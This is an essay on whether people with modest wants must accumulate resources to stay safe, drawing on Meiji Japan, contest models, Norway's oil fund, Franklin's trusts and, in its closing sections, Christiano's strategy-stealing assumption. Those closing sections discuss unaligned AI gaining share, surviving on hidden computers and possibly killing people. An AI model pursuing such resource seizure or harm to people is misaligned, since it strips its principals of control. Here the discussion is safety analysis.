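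In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived near Edo (now Tokyo) with four ships armed with shell guns. According to Saito (2011), in *The Economic History of the Restoration Period, 1853-1885*, the ships faced a fort with 99 cannon, most of them short mortars. The Japanese had built about 600 coastal forts since the start of the century, the earliest of which were earth mounds with wooden cannon. They had therefore seen the danger and spent heavily on defence for fifty years, but their money bought much less military force than the United States could buy.

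In 1858 Japan signed commercial treaties with the United States, Britain, France, Russia and the Netherlands. Japan kept its territory, but these "unequal treaties" took away its control over tariffs, holding most import duties at 5%, and put Western traders in the treaty ports outside the jurisdiction of Japanese courts. Saito notes that the historian Shinya Sugiyama thinks the treaties also protected Japanese business, because the system made it harder for Western firms to enter the domestic market.

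Rearming was expensive for a state that relied mainly on a rice tax. In Choshu, one of the stronger domains, farming supplied 97% of the government's revenue in the 1840s. The shogunate paid for most of its new weapons by debasing the coinage in 1860, and by 1869 prices in much of the country had risen fivefold. Japanese who studied Western weapons came to believe that the West's military strength depended on its industry. Their programme became "rich country, strong army". The domains adopted this slogan first, and the Meiji government took it over after the shogunate fell in 1868.

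The army did become strong. Programmes to enlarge the army and navy took about 38% of spending in the 1897–98 budget. Japan Press Weekly, a news service close to the Japanese Communist Party, puts the cost of the war with China in 1894–95 at 233 million yen and that of the war with Russia in 1904–05 at 1.83 billion, nearly eight times as much. Japan regained the authority to try foreigners in its own courts in 1899 and full control of its tariffs in 1911, by which time it had also taken Taiwan and Korea.

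### Was Japan closed, and had it given up guns?

Historians now reject much of the older view that Japan was sealed and disarmed. In *Foreign Relations in Early Modern Japan*, Arano argues that Japan dealt with the outside world through four "portals": Nagasaki for the Dutch and Chinese, Satsuma for Ryukyu, Tsushima for Korea, and Matsumae for the Ainu. Korea sent the shoguns 12 missions and Ryukyu sent 18. China and Korea restricted travel and trade in similar ways. Arano credits this shared system, which included rules for returning shipwrecked sailors, with keeping the peace in East Asia until the second half of the nineteenth century.

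The claim about guns comes mostly from Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, who wrote in 1979 that the Japanese stopped using firearms for over 200 years after 1637. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, reports that Japanese historians dismiss this as contrary to the archives. Villagers in part of the Kumamoto domain owned 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the villages of Shiiba mountain, 955 households owned 436 guns in 1745, and the number of guns had grown to 586 by 1836. Villagers used guns to hunt and to keep boar and deer off their crops. So the Japanese kept their guns, but they had little reason to improve them because they had no foreign enemy to fight.

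A state is also only loosely like an agent with satiable wants. The shogun, some 260 lords, their warriors, the merchants and the peasants wanted different things, and in 1868 an alliance led by the domains of Satsuma and Choshu overthrew the shogunate. A reviewer of *Averting a Great Divergence*, Peer Vries's history of the Japanese state and economy, objects to its claim that the state "wanted" to develop Japan. The reviewer points out that individual officials all over Asia wanted development, and many failed to achieve it.

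*Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng 2018) explains the difference between Japan and China partly by size. The weakest of the states that the Western powers threatened collapsed. Japan was small enough to gain from pooling its resources under one government, while China had to defend a long coast and a long land frontier at once, which was hard to organise from a single centre. Japan's success also shows that a satiable people can lose what it values by defending itself. To keep the country independent, the Meiji government abolished the domains and, in 1876, took away the warriors' right to wear swords. Anyone whose satiable value was the Tokugawa way of life lost it through these reforms.

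### A contest over what each side wants

A simple model explains why a satiable side might expect to be safe without accumulating much. Suppose two sides compete for a prize, and each side's chance of winning is its share of their total effort. The economist Gordon Tullock introduced this formula, and Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, applies it to wars, lawsuits and elections. Let V₁ and V₂ be the most effort that each side would give up to have the prize for certain, and C₁ and C₂ the effort each one makes. Side 1 expects to gain

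V₁C₁/(C₁ + C₂) − C₁

It keeps adding effort until one more unit raises its expected winnings by exactly one unit, and side 2 does the same. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own effort, this gives

V₁C₂/(C₁ + C₂)² = 1 and V₂C₁/(C₁ + C₂)² = 1

Dividing one equation by the other gives C₁/C₂ = V₁/V₂. Each side's effort is proportional to how much it values the prize, so side 1 wins with probability V₁/(V₁ + V₂).

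Suppose a side with satiable values lives in a small homeland that provides nearly everything it needs, and a distant land is 99 times as large. A rival whose value is linear in land values the distant land 99 times as much as the homeland.

| Prize | Value to satiable side | Value to rival | Satiable side's effort | Rival's effort | Satiable side's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland | 99 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 99% |
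| Distant land | 1 | 99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1% |

The satiable side almost always keeps the homeland it needs, though it loses the resources it hardly wants. It spends effort worth only about 1% of the homeland's value to it. However, the 99% chance of keeping the homeland applies to a single contest. If the rival tried again every generation, the satiable side would more likely than not have lost its homeland after 69 generations.

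Hirshleifer points out that this formula rules out peace. If both sides made no effort and shared the prize, either could take all of it with the smallest effort, so one of them would. He proposes another formula, in which success depends on the difference between the two efforts:

p₁ = 1/(1 + exp(k(C₂ − C₁)))

With k = 0.04 and a prize that each side values at 100, one equilibrium is for both sides to make no effort and keep half. If one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100, the side that values it less makes no effort. Its opponent makes about 66 units of effort and gets 93.3% of the prize, compared with 80% under Tullock's formula. The other side keeps 6.7% without fighting, because a victor can rarely find and extract everything. Hirshleifer thinks this version suits conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired victors. It also fits the Tokugawa centuries better than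 Tullock's does, since Japan and its neighbours armed very little against one another.

### When the rival's effort becomes cheap

The satiable side's security depends on effort costing both sides the same. A rival that has won the distant land may be able to use it to build ships and guns at a much lower cost. If a unit of effort costs the rival c and the satiable side 1, the satiable side's chance of winning becomes cV₁/(cV₁ + V₂). The table applies this formula to the homeland.

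| Rival's cost per unit of effort | Satiable side's chance | Satiable side's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.98 |
| 1/10 | 91% | 8.2 |
| 1/99 | 50% | 24.8 |
| 1/1,000 | 9% | 8.1 |

When the rival needs only 1/99 of the defender's resources for each unit of effort, this advantage exactly offsets the defender's stronger motive. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) surveys earlier models with the same feature. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026) extends it to contests with many battles. In its model, if both sides have the same prize at stake, the side that needs half the resources per unit of effort makes twice the effort in every battle.

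As the opponent grows stronger, the defender's effort rises until the odds are even and then falls, because an extra unit of effort achieves less and less. Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, similarly finds that when the favourite comes to want the prize more, the favourite tries harder and the underdog tries less. A people may therefore spend little on defence either because it is very safe or because it has no hope of defending itself.

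Perry's visit seems to fit the bottom half of this table. The United States had much less at stake in Japan than the Japanese did, but it could threaten their capital with four ships.

A satiable side that saw this coming would fight for the distant land as a defence, even though it has almost no use for the land itself. Suppose that winning the land would cut the rival's cost of effort to 1/99. After subtracting the cost of its own effort, the satiable side can expect about 97 units from the homeland contest if the rival does not have the distant land, and about 25 if it does. Denying the rival the land is therefore worth about 72 units to the satiable side, in addition to the one unit that the land itself is worth to it. It spends about 18 units on the contest for the distant land instead of 0.01, and its chance of winning rises from 1% to 42%.

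Some Meiji leaders reasoned this way. In 1890 the prime minister, Yamagata Aritomo, told parliament that Japan had to guard a "line of advantage" beyond its borders as well as its own territory, and he had Korea in mind. Japan fought China and then Russia for influence there and annexed Korea in 1910. Manchuria then became the approach to Korea, and Japan seized it in 1931. Each gain brought a new border to guard, so this kind of defensive motive has no obvious stopping point. It is hard to know how much of the expansion was defensive, because Japanese leaders also wanted prestige, markets and raw materials.

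### Attack, defence and unreadable intentions

The model also assumes that effort is equally effective in attack and defence. If the attacker's effort is *a* times as effective, the defender's chance is V₁/(V₁ + *a*V₂). For the homeland, this is 91% if attack is ten times as effective as defence, and 99.9% if defence is ten times as effective as attack. If Hanson and Sandberg are right that settled star systems could keep out invaders, a satiable civilisation would have the defender's advantage. Japan in 1853 was closer to the case where attack is more effective, since attackers with steamships could choose where to strike along a coast that 600 forts did not adequately protect.

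Even two satiable neighbours may arm against each other if neither can tell what the other wants. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this problem, the security dilemma, in a 1978 article. Much of what a state does to make itself safer makes its neighbours less safe, and their response can leave everyone worse off. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and the weapons for both look the same. It nearly disappears when defence is easier and a state can build defences that are plainly useless for conquest, such as fixed fortifications.

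Suppose two neighbours each value their own homeland at 99 and the other's at 1. If both know this, each makes about one unit of effort. If each wrongly believes the other also values its land at 99, each puts about 25 units into defence. Each then sees its neighbour building the forces a conqueror would build, which seems to confirm its mistaken belief. A satiable state can also become greedy later or come under a new government, so its neighbours may have reason to arm even if they read its present intentions correctly.

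Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) show in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* that patience can increase this waste, even though patient states have more to gain from lasting cooperation. In their model, conflict wastes more when the parties value the future more, when their resources can grow faster and when fighting is more effective. A party that wins resources now can use them in later rounds, so a party that cares about those rounds fights harder for the early advantage.

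Grossman and Mendoza (2002), in *Scarcity and Appropriative Competition*, find a related effect in a model of people who compete for the resources they need to survive. Each person's share of the resources equals their share of the total effort, and eating more raises their chance of surviving to the next period. Scarcity makes people fight harder, because each extra unit of food then adds more to that chance. Expecting plenty in the future also makes them fight harder, because they have more to live for. If resources are scarce today, better prospects can even make everyone worse off overall. A satiable people who expect to flourish for a billion years may therefore fight harder to defend themselves than people who expect little.

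### How much defence is enough

If safety depends on relative effort, defence has to grow as the rival does. In the example, the satiable side has a fairly large margin. It keeps at least a 90% chance of holding its homeland until the rival can produce 11 times as much effort from the same resources. If the rival's strength grew by 5% a year and the defender's stayed the same, the margin would last about 49 years. After that, the defender's strength would also have to grow by 5% a year, as the saver's capital did in the earlier model of two owners. The satiable side would then need to accumulate about as fast as an insatiable one, though from a smaller base.

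Safety may instead depend on making an attack unprofitable. The rival values the homeland at only 1, so it can never expect to gain more than 1 by attacking, however easy attacking becomes. A defender that can reliably inflict a greater loss than that on any attacker has enough defence, even if the attacker grows. Around 1960, the French general Pierre Gallois made a version of this argument for nuclear weapons, under the name of proportional deterrence. He argued that a medium-sized country only needs to be able to do more damage than its conquest would be worth. A rival with a linear value is in one respect easy to deter, since it never becomes so rich that it stops minding a loss. But a much stronger rival might block the retaliation by destroying the defender's weapons before they can be fired, and then defence has to keep pace with the rival's strength.

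In practice, governments seldom calculate either amount. *Japan Targets 2% Defense Spending* recounts that in 1976 the prime minister, Miki Takeo, capped defence at 1% of national output. The government dropped the official limit in 1987 but mostly kept to it for decades. This rule tied spending to the size of Japan's economy rather than the strength of its neighbours. Japan could keep the ceiling low because the United States had promised to defend it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Japan set a target of 2% by fiscal 2027. The invasion changed many people's estimate of how likely an attack on Japan was, even though no state had attacked it.

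### Small states since 1945

Many countries today survive next to much stronger neighbours without trying to match them. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, and Iceland has never had a standing one. Weakness was far more dangerous in the nineteenth century. Koyama and colleagues cite Korea, Vietnam and Sulu (a sultanate in what is now the Philippines) as small Asian states that lost their sovereignty to the pressures that Japan survived.

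In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal studied the deaths of states since 1816. About a quarter of the states on her list died violently, nearly all of them by 1945. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were especially likely to die, often because each rival feared that the other would take them first. The satiable side in the model fights for distant land for the same reason. Fazal attributes the decline in violent deaths after 1945 largely to a norm against conquest, which the United States especially supported. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, for example, an American-led coalition drove it out within seven months.

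In the contest, the norm adds an outside penalty for attacking. When effort uses up resources at the same rate for both sides, the rival in the example expects to gain only a ten-thousandth of a unit from attacking the homeland, so even slight sanctions would deter it, but someone has to be strong enough to impose them. A commenter on Hanson's *Long Views Are Competitive* described the permanent members of the UN Security Council as a cartel that stopped expansionist wars mainly to prevent new empires from forming. On this account, weak states such as Lebanon survive because strong ones enforce the rule. Other explanations include nuclear weapons, trade and the difficulty of governing a hostile population, and their effects are hard to separate from the norm's. If the norm does matter, small states still need defensive accumulation, but other states do it for them and could stop.

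The norm has also weakened, or was always narrower than it seemed. Dan Altman, another political scientist, found in 2020 that attempts to conquer whole states had become rare after 1945 but that states kept seizing small pieces of territory. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022 and claimed four more regions later that year. The norm did not deter the 2022 invasion, and Ukraine survived the first assault through its own resistance and weapons from abroad. The United States had done the most to uphold the norm, but in January 2025 Donald Trump, then president-elect, declined to rule out using force to acquire Greenland.

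## Norway's oil fund and accumulation by managers

People with modest wants can hire specialists to accumulate wealth for them, and can live on part of the proceeds. Norway has done this since 1996 with its income from oil and gas. Its Government Pension Fund Global, usually called the oil fund, held 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is about $2.3 trillion, or roughly $400,000 for each Norwegian.

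In such an arrangement, a delegate acts for a principal, the party whose values the arrangement should serve, but the delegate may want something else. A satiable people could therefore keep up with insatiable rivals in wealth and still lose, because its managers had come to use that wealth for their own ends.

### Who owns the fund and who runs it

According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Pension Fund 2025* (2025), the Norwegian state owns the fund, and its legal purposes are to help pay for pensions and to spread the benefit of the oil over present and future generations. The ministry sets the overall strategy, including the 70% share that goes into equities, and parliament endorses the most important choices. Norges Bank, the central bank, has a mandate to seek "the highest possible return, given an acceptable level of risk". Its investment arm, Norges Bank Investment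 Management, does the daily work and invests all the money outside Norway. In the ministry's *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026), the government adds that the fund is a tool only for long-term saving.

The state pays its net income from oil and gas into the fund and each year withdraws enough to cover the deficit in the rest of its budget. A spending rule limits these withdrawals over time to the fund's expected return after inflation. The ministry put this return at 4% in 2001 and lowered it to 3% from the 2018 budget, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026*. The state should spend less than that in normal years so that it can spend more in a recession or after markets fall. The ministry estimates that spending 2.7% in normal years would average about 3% over time. For 2027 the government proposed spending 608.4 billion kroner, or 2.7% of the fund,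 according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026).

### How the fund grows

In June 2026, the fund was worth 22,683 billion kroner. About two thirds of that came from investment returns after costs. The state had contributed 5,598 billion, the oil income left over after each year's spending, and most of the rest came from a weaker krone. These figures are from Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments* (2026), which also reports an average real return of 4.51% a year after costs since 1998.

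If the state spent 2.7% of the fund each year and the fund kept earning 4.51%, the fund would grow by about 1.8% a year even without new oil money. The table leaves out new oil money, starts from the fund's value in September 2026 and gives amounts in billions of kroner at today's prices.

| Real return | Spending rate | Fund after 100 years | Spending in the first year | Spending after 100 years |
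|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.51% | 2.7% | 132,000 | 594 | 3,570 |
| 3% | 2.7% | 29,700 | 594 | 802 |
| 3% | 3% | 22,000 | 660 | 660 |
| 3% | 4% | 8,100 | 881 | 322 |

If the fund returned 3% a year and Norwegians spent 4% of it each year, it would shrink, and after 29 years it would pay out less per year than if they had spent 3%.

A wish to pay pensions indefinitely was enough to build one of the largest investors in the world. Nobody involved has to want a larger fund for its own sake. The spending rule is meant to hold the fund roughly steady, but the fund has grown because returns beat the ministry's estimate and oil income kept arriving.

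But Norway's limit on spending from the fund rises as the fund grows. Spending went from 410 billion kroner in 2024 to a planned 579 billion in 2026 without exceeding 3% of the fund, and the fund now pays for more than a quarter of the state budget. Norway therefore resembles the owner in the earlier model who spent a fixed percentage of its wealth and whose share fell towards zero. If a rival of the same size earned 4.51% and spent nothing, Norway would have about 7% of their combined wealth after a century.

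### What a delegate can cost

Managers charge for their work, and a small yearly charge compounds just as a return does. Suppose an owner invests 100 units for a century at a real return of 4.5% and spends nothing. At the end of each year, a fixed percentage of the fund goes to the managers.

| Yearly leak | Fund after 100 years | Lost to the leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,159 | 0% |
| 0.05% | 7,761 | 5% |
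| 1% | 2,986 | 63% |

If a manager takes a fee of 1% a year and reinvests it at the same return as the fund, the manager will own 63% of the combined wealth after a century, without stealing anything or breaking its contract. Norway's fund has cost about 0.05% a year to run over the past ten years, and 0.038% in 2025.

A manager may also take risks that the owner would refuse. Suppose the manager keeps 10% of any gain, bears no losses, and can bet 20 units of the owner's money on a fair coin toss. If the bet wins, the manager gets 2 units and the owner gets 18. If it loses, the owner loses all 20. On average, the manager gains 1 unit per bet and the owner loses 1, so the manager has a reason to bet as often as possible.

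Norway leaves its managers little room for this. The Ministry of Finance sets a benchmark index, a list of thousands of shares and bonds with a weight for each, and Norges Bank may depart from it only within limits. The ministry attributes about 97% of the fund's value to the money paid in and the return on the benchmark. Two academics it hired to review the managers estimated that departures from the benchmark had added more than 400 billion kroner after costs by the end of 2024. Politicians chose most of the fund's risk, which can still be large. In the first quarter of 2026 the fund lost 1,270 billion kroner, about half of it because the krone rose, and it more than made up the loss in the second quarter.

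The benchmark is also used to measure the managers' success, and a measure can replace the purpose behind it. In 2025 the fund earned 15.1%, but its managers fell short by this measure because the benchmark returned 0.28 percentage points more. If the benchmark had fallen by 30% and the fund by 29%, they would have succeeded. This is a reasonable way to judge people who don't control the markets, but it is almost no guide to whether Norway can pay its pensions.

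Pressure to spend comes from the principal. In November 2026 the government's allies in parliament secured cheaper diesel, childcare and dental care in a deal that added 7.4 billion kroner to the next year's spending from the fund, as Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026) reports. This is only 0.03% of the fund, but paying that amount every year forever would take about 247 billion kroner of capital at a 3% return. Norwegians not yet born also have a claim on this money but cannot vote, so the spending rule protects them only as long as today's voters want it to.

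### The ethical exclusions

Norwegians also want the fund to avoid profiting from serious wrongdoing. In 2004 the government set up a Council on Ethics to recommend companies that the fund should not own, and by March 2026 the list had 206 companies, according to El País' *Un faro moral entre tiburones financieros* (2026). Ola Mestad, who later chaired the council, recalls that in 2006 it recommended selling the fund's shares in Walmart over human rights violations in its supply chains. Walmart had not answered the council's questions, but once the sale became public its executives called Norway's ambassador and asked to see the finance minister. The minister politely told them that the council was responsible for the list.

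The arrangement weakened in 2025. That August the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar over the use of the company's bulldozers in Gaza and the West Bank, and the Trump administration protested. On 4 November parliament ordered a review of the ethical rules and stopped the council from recommending exclusions in the meantime. The council now passes its findings privately to the fund's managers. By mid-October 2026 the managers had not sold the fund's shares in any company on ethical grounds since the change, according to MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny*.

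If pursuing returns had changed the owners' other values, one would expect them to relax the ethical exclusions when these became expensive, and there is some evidence that they did. Investor.bg's *Норвегия замразява етичните съображения за инвестиции на инвестиционния си фонд* notes that suspending the ethical rules let the fund keep Microsoft and Amazon, which the old rules might have forced it to sell because of their links to Israel's war in Gaza. Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, pointed out that ten companies made up more than 20% of the fund's share portfolio, so a single decision could matter far more than in the past.

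Suppose the fund had to sell a fifth of its shares, and those shares then returned two percentage points a year more than their replacements. The fund would lose about 65 billion kroner a year, almost nine times what its management cost in 2025. Losing 0.3% of its value each year would leave the fund a quarter smaller after a century than it would otherwise have been. The excluded shares could just as well do worse than their replacements, in which case the exclusions would cost nothing.

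The owners' values may also have changed. Early in 2025 opposition politicians wanted to let the fund buy shares in large weapons makers because Europe was rearming. According to Forbes Hrvatska's *Norveška suspendirala preporuke o prodaji etički sporne imovine*, members of the Progress Party called it hypocritical to bar Lockheed Martin from the fund while Norway bought its F-35 fighters. The review committee made a similar proposal in its October 2026 report. It would keep the ban on makers of nuclear weapons but exempt companies based in nuclear-armed allies, and would let the fund invest in makers of weapons that Norway needs for its own defence. Realtid's *Norska oljefonden kan få investera i kärnvapen efter förslag om regeländring* reports that Amnesty and the Norwegian Red Cross object, and that parliament is expected to vote in mid-2027.

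A change of values explains the proposals about weapons fairly well, but it explains the suspension less well. In May 2025 the finance ministry refused to relax the rules on weapons makers, and a deputy minister said that ethical criteria should not change ad hoc. Within six months the ministry had asked parliament to suspend exclusions of every kind. Nobody has shown that Norwegians came to care less about human rights in that time, but the risk of acting on them had clearly risen. The government denied that it was afraid of the United States, but Ingrid Fiskaa, a Socialist Left MP, said that fear of Trump's reaction had undoubtedly motivated those who voted for the suspension.

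But the owners have put up some resistance. Later that month, Labour and two smaller parties agreed in their budget deal to press Norges Bank to comply with the Genocide Convention, The Jerusalem Post reported.

The dispute also complicates the case for defensive accumulation. Wealth kept at home can pay for a country's defence, but investing it in a stronger country gives that country leverage over the owner. More than half of the fund's benchmark is American, so the United States could do Norway great harm through taxes or sanctions.

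### Franklin's two trusts

In 1789, the year before he died, Benjamin Franklin added a codicil to his will that left Boston and Philadelphia £1,000 each (then about $4,400) to build up for 200 years after his death. The cities were to lend the money at 5% interest to married tradesmen under 25 who had completed an apprenticeship. Each could borrow between £15 and £60, needed two respectable citizens to guarantee the loan, and had to repay a tenth of it every year. The city would then lend the repayments to someone else.

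Franklin calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a century. The city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the other £31,000 for a second century, after which it would have grown to £4,061,000. The city would receive £1,061,000 of that and the state £3 million. His arithmetic was sound, since 5% a year multiplies a sum by about 131 in a hundred years, but he assumed that the whole fund would always be on loan and that every borrower would repay.

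The table converts his forecasts into dollars at the exchange rate of 1790. The other amounts are approximate.

| | Forecast | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 100 years | $580,000 | $391,000 | $90,000 |
| Yearly growth in the first century | 5% | 4.6% | 3.1% |
| In 1990 | $18 million | $4.5 million | $2 million |

Boston's money grew one and a half percentage points a year faster than Philadelphia's, which left Boston with more than four times as much after the first century. In both cities, factories were replacing the workshops that trained apprentices, so suitable borrowers became scarce, and some borrowers failed to repay. Philadelphia's managers were slow to pursue bad debts, while Boston's put most of the money into a life insurance company that invested it at compound interest. In the second century, Philadelphia went back to lending to residents, mainly for mortgages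 in the later decades, and Boston continued to favour investment.

Boston served Franklin better than Philadelphia did if he mainly wanted the money to grow. But he had wanted to help young tradesmen get started, as two lenders had once helped him, and Boston's fund grew so well partly because its managers had largely stopped helping them. The money eventually served something close to his purpose. Boston used its first payout to help found a trade school. Philadelphia's first payout went to the Franklin Institute, a science museum, but in 1990 the city chose to spend its share on scholarships for students learning a trade.

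### Legal limits on accumulation

Few private fortunes could have followed Franklin's plan, because the law restricted how long the dead could control property. Charitable trusts such as Franklin's were largely exempt. In 1797 the London merchant Peter Thellusson died and left most of his fortune to accumulate until every son and grandson then living had died. The courts upheld his will, but Parliament was alarmed at how large the fortune might become, and in 1800 it limited most new accumulations to 21 years or a few similar periods. Thellusson's fortune never grew as large as Parliament feared, because legal costs and poor management had consumed most of the growth by the time the trust ended in the 1850s.

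Even charities face legal limits on accumulating wealth. In the mid-twentieth century, a New York lawyer, Jonathan Holdeen, set up trusts that were to accumulate income for up to 1,000 years and then pay for the government of Pennsylvania. The state's courts struck down the accumulation and ordered the trusts to pay out their income. Since 1969, American private foundations have had to distribute about 5% of their assets each year, a higher rate than the average real return of Norway's fund.

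The selection worry applies only if no law wipes out a leading accumulator's advantage. Laws restricting how long trusts could last and accumulate income once did much to wipe out such advantages, but legislators have since relaxed several of them. England removed its limit on accumulation for most new private trusts in 2010, though it caps their duration at 125 years. South Dakota and some other American states let private trusts last forever.

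### What kept the managers in check

Norway's managers work for an owner who can dismiss them. They publish every investment, an auditor reports on the fund's accounts, and the ministry regularly pays outsiders to check whether active management is worth its cost. Philadelphia's fund had an owner too, but for long periods nobody with power over it gave much attention to the unpaid loans. The young tradesmen who lost most from this neglect could not demand better oversight.

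A spending rule restrains the owner as well as the manager. Norway's rule is only a guideline, and a majority in parliament could drop it at any time. It has lasted for 25 years because successive governments supported it and returns were good enough to let spending rise, so it would be much harder to keep through a decade of losses.

The courts gave Franklin's trusts stronger protection. His descendants sued for the Philadelphia money around 1890 and lost, and in 1960 the highest court in Massachusetts refused to let the Boston fund end early. Judges could enforce the 200-year term because Franklin had written down the sums, the dates and the recipients. They could say much less about whether the managers were still helping the people he had in mind, which would also matter if the managers were AI systems. It took people who cared about the original purpose to notice that the money had grown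 while the loans had dwindled.

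## People who let AI systems compete for them

AI systems may one day do most of the work of competing for resources, such as running companies, choosing investments and designing weapons. People with satiable values could then use these systems much as Norwegians use fund managers. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered how people would fare if some AI systems competed against them.

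Christiano supposes that people control 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI, whose aims conflict with people's, controls the other 1%. We might hope that people would eventually use at least 99% of the universe's resources, on average, for things they like. This hope depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any plan an unaligned AI has for shaping the long run, a group of people with similar resources has an equally good plan for gaining flexible influence, meaning resources and power they can later use for any purpose.

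The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, for example, the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method. Christiano expects people's AI systems to use whatever procedure an unaligned AI used to find its plan, so they wouldn't have to watch it and copy its moves.

If the assumption holds, satiable people can tell their AI systems to compete now and decide later what they want, without losing any of their share. A community can keep its claim to a million galaxies until it finds out whether it wants them all or needs only one. Shulman's Eudaimonians also expanded first and used their resources later, but they knew from the start what they wanted them for.

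### Taylor's symmetry argument

Christiano's figure of 99% comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In these games, each player chooses an action and receives a share of a prize. The shares are never negative, add up to 1, and may depend on facts that nobody knows. The games are symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they also swap shares.

Taylor proves that for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the prize, provided it knows how the other side chooses its actions. With k = 100, the proof goes like this:

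1. People divide into 99 groups, each as large as the unaligned AI's side.
2. Each group chooses its actions at random, with the same probabilities as the AI but independently of the other groups.
3. All 100 sides are now interchangeable, so each expects the same share.
4. The shares add up to 1, so each side expects 1/100 and people together expect 99/100.

The 99 groups don't have to coordinate with one another. This helps because, as Taylor notes, a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

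A minority gets no such guarantee. In another of Taylor's games, everyone picks a number, and only those who pick the most popular one share the prize. A majority can choose a number at random and have all its members pick it. If there are 1,000 numbers, the minority can then expect at most 0.1% of the prize in total. Satiable people could be in the minority's position if those with insatiable values already own most of the wealth.

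Copying also gets harder outside such simple games. A plan for mining an asteroid is useless to a group that can't reach one, and Taylor concedes that it isn't obvious how one side could adapt another's strategy to its own circumstances. Christiano's version avoids this problem by matching the AI's method of finding plans, but it assumes that people can do this, which Taylor's theorem doesn't prove.

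The last step of the proof works only if the total is fixed. Otherwise, people can match the AI's share and still lose a lot. Suppose 100 sides hold one unit each, and any side can launch an attack that wins it half a unit but makes the others lose 0.9 units in total.

| | People hold | AI holds | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attacks | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| Only the AI attacks | 98.1 | 1.5 | 1.5% |
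| Everyone attacks | 59.4 | 0.6 | 1% |

If people copy the AI, they keep its share at 1% but lose two fifths of what they had. People with a saturation point of 80 units would do better to ignore the attack and accept a slightly smaller share, unless the AI could repeat it many times.

The theorem is also about averages. If two equal sides fight a war that one of them must win outright, each wins half the prize on average but ends up with all or nothing. A satiable side would much prefer an equal division if half were enough for it.

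### Deciding later what to want

In *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Christiano proposes separating two activities that people now do together. Deliberation is working out what we want by thinking, learning and settling disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. He fears that competition will speed up over the next century and change people's values before they have thought them through.

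Two rivals, Alice and Bob, could agree to stop competing while they think, but they would have to halt both fighting and any economic development that might later give one of them an advantage. Christiano suggests that each could instead delegate the competition to AI systems that make money, fight and keep their owner safe. Alice's and Bob's own efforts would eventually make so little difference to the competition that they could spend all their time deliberating, and then tell the AI systems what to do with their winnings.

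Taking time to think before settling space might lose very little. Christiano guesses that each year's delay loses about a billionth of the potential value, so thirty years would lose about three parts in a hundred million. But that is the loss to everyone combined, and a group that delayed while a nearby rival launched probes could lose almost everything. Christiano's best guess is that fast-moving parties would agree early on to protect those who needed decades to decide, but he doesn't consider this outcome especially likely.

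If competition no longer affected how people think, it would no longer correct their mistakes. Christiano admits he is often glad that some dysfunctional ways of thinking will probably become obsolete. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long debated these questions with him, is more worried. He suggests that good habits of reasoning spread largely because the societies that had them conquered others or became richer, and that without this pressure, habits of thought might drift like fashions in clothing.

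Dai thinks that failures of deliberation could easily destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guesses that failures the wisest living people could avoid would destroy 10%, and that competition would prevent perhaps half of these. He guesses that failures that are harder to avoid would destroy another 10%. These estimates are all guesses, and Dai acknowledges that direct evidence of permanent decline is hard to get.

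A group with satiable values has more to fear from bad reasoning than from losing some of its share of resources. If it controls a billion galaxies and needs only one, it can lose nearly all of them without harm. But if it tells its AI systems to make a mistaken belief permanent, it may live badly forever, even with all the resources it needs. Christiano would therefore consider restricting some of the binding commitments that AI could make possible.

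### Why satiable people may fall behind

Christiano lists eleven ways in which the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. In a comment on the essay, Lukas Finnveden sorts most of them into groups, and several are especially important for satiable people.

People can more easily build AI systems and institutions for goals that are easy to check. Anyone can count paperclips or read a bank balance, but it is much harder to tell whether a village is flourishing. An AI system that serves the village may therefore be less effective than one that makes paperclips. The table shows what happens if people start with 99% of resources and their AI systems have one of three handicaps.

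| Handicap | People's share after 100 years | After 500 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single loss of 10% | 98.9% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Growth 0.1 points a year slower | 98.9% | 98.4% | 97.3% |
| Growth 1 point a year slower | 97.3% | 40% | 0.4% |

A single loss hardly matters, but people can eventually lose almost everything if their growth stays slower than their competitors'. They could reduce this handicap by asking their AI systems for money or computing power, which are easy to measure, and deciding later how to use them.

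People also have to stay alive, which takes food, clean air and protection from new diseases, whereas an unaligned AI might survive on a few hidden computers. If keeping people alive takes a fixed amount of resources, it hardly reduces their share of a growing economy. But if a rival killed them, their AI systems might control 99% of resources with nobody left to decide how to use them. Dai adds that some people might want to end all life to end suffering, and Christiano agrees that anyone who wants a barren universe has an advantage, because they have nobody to keep alive.

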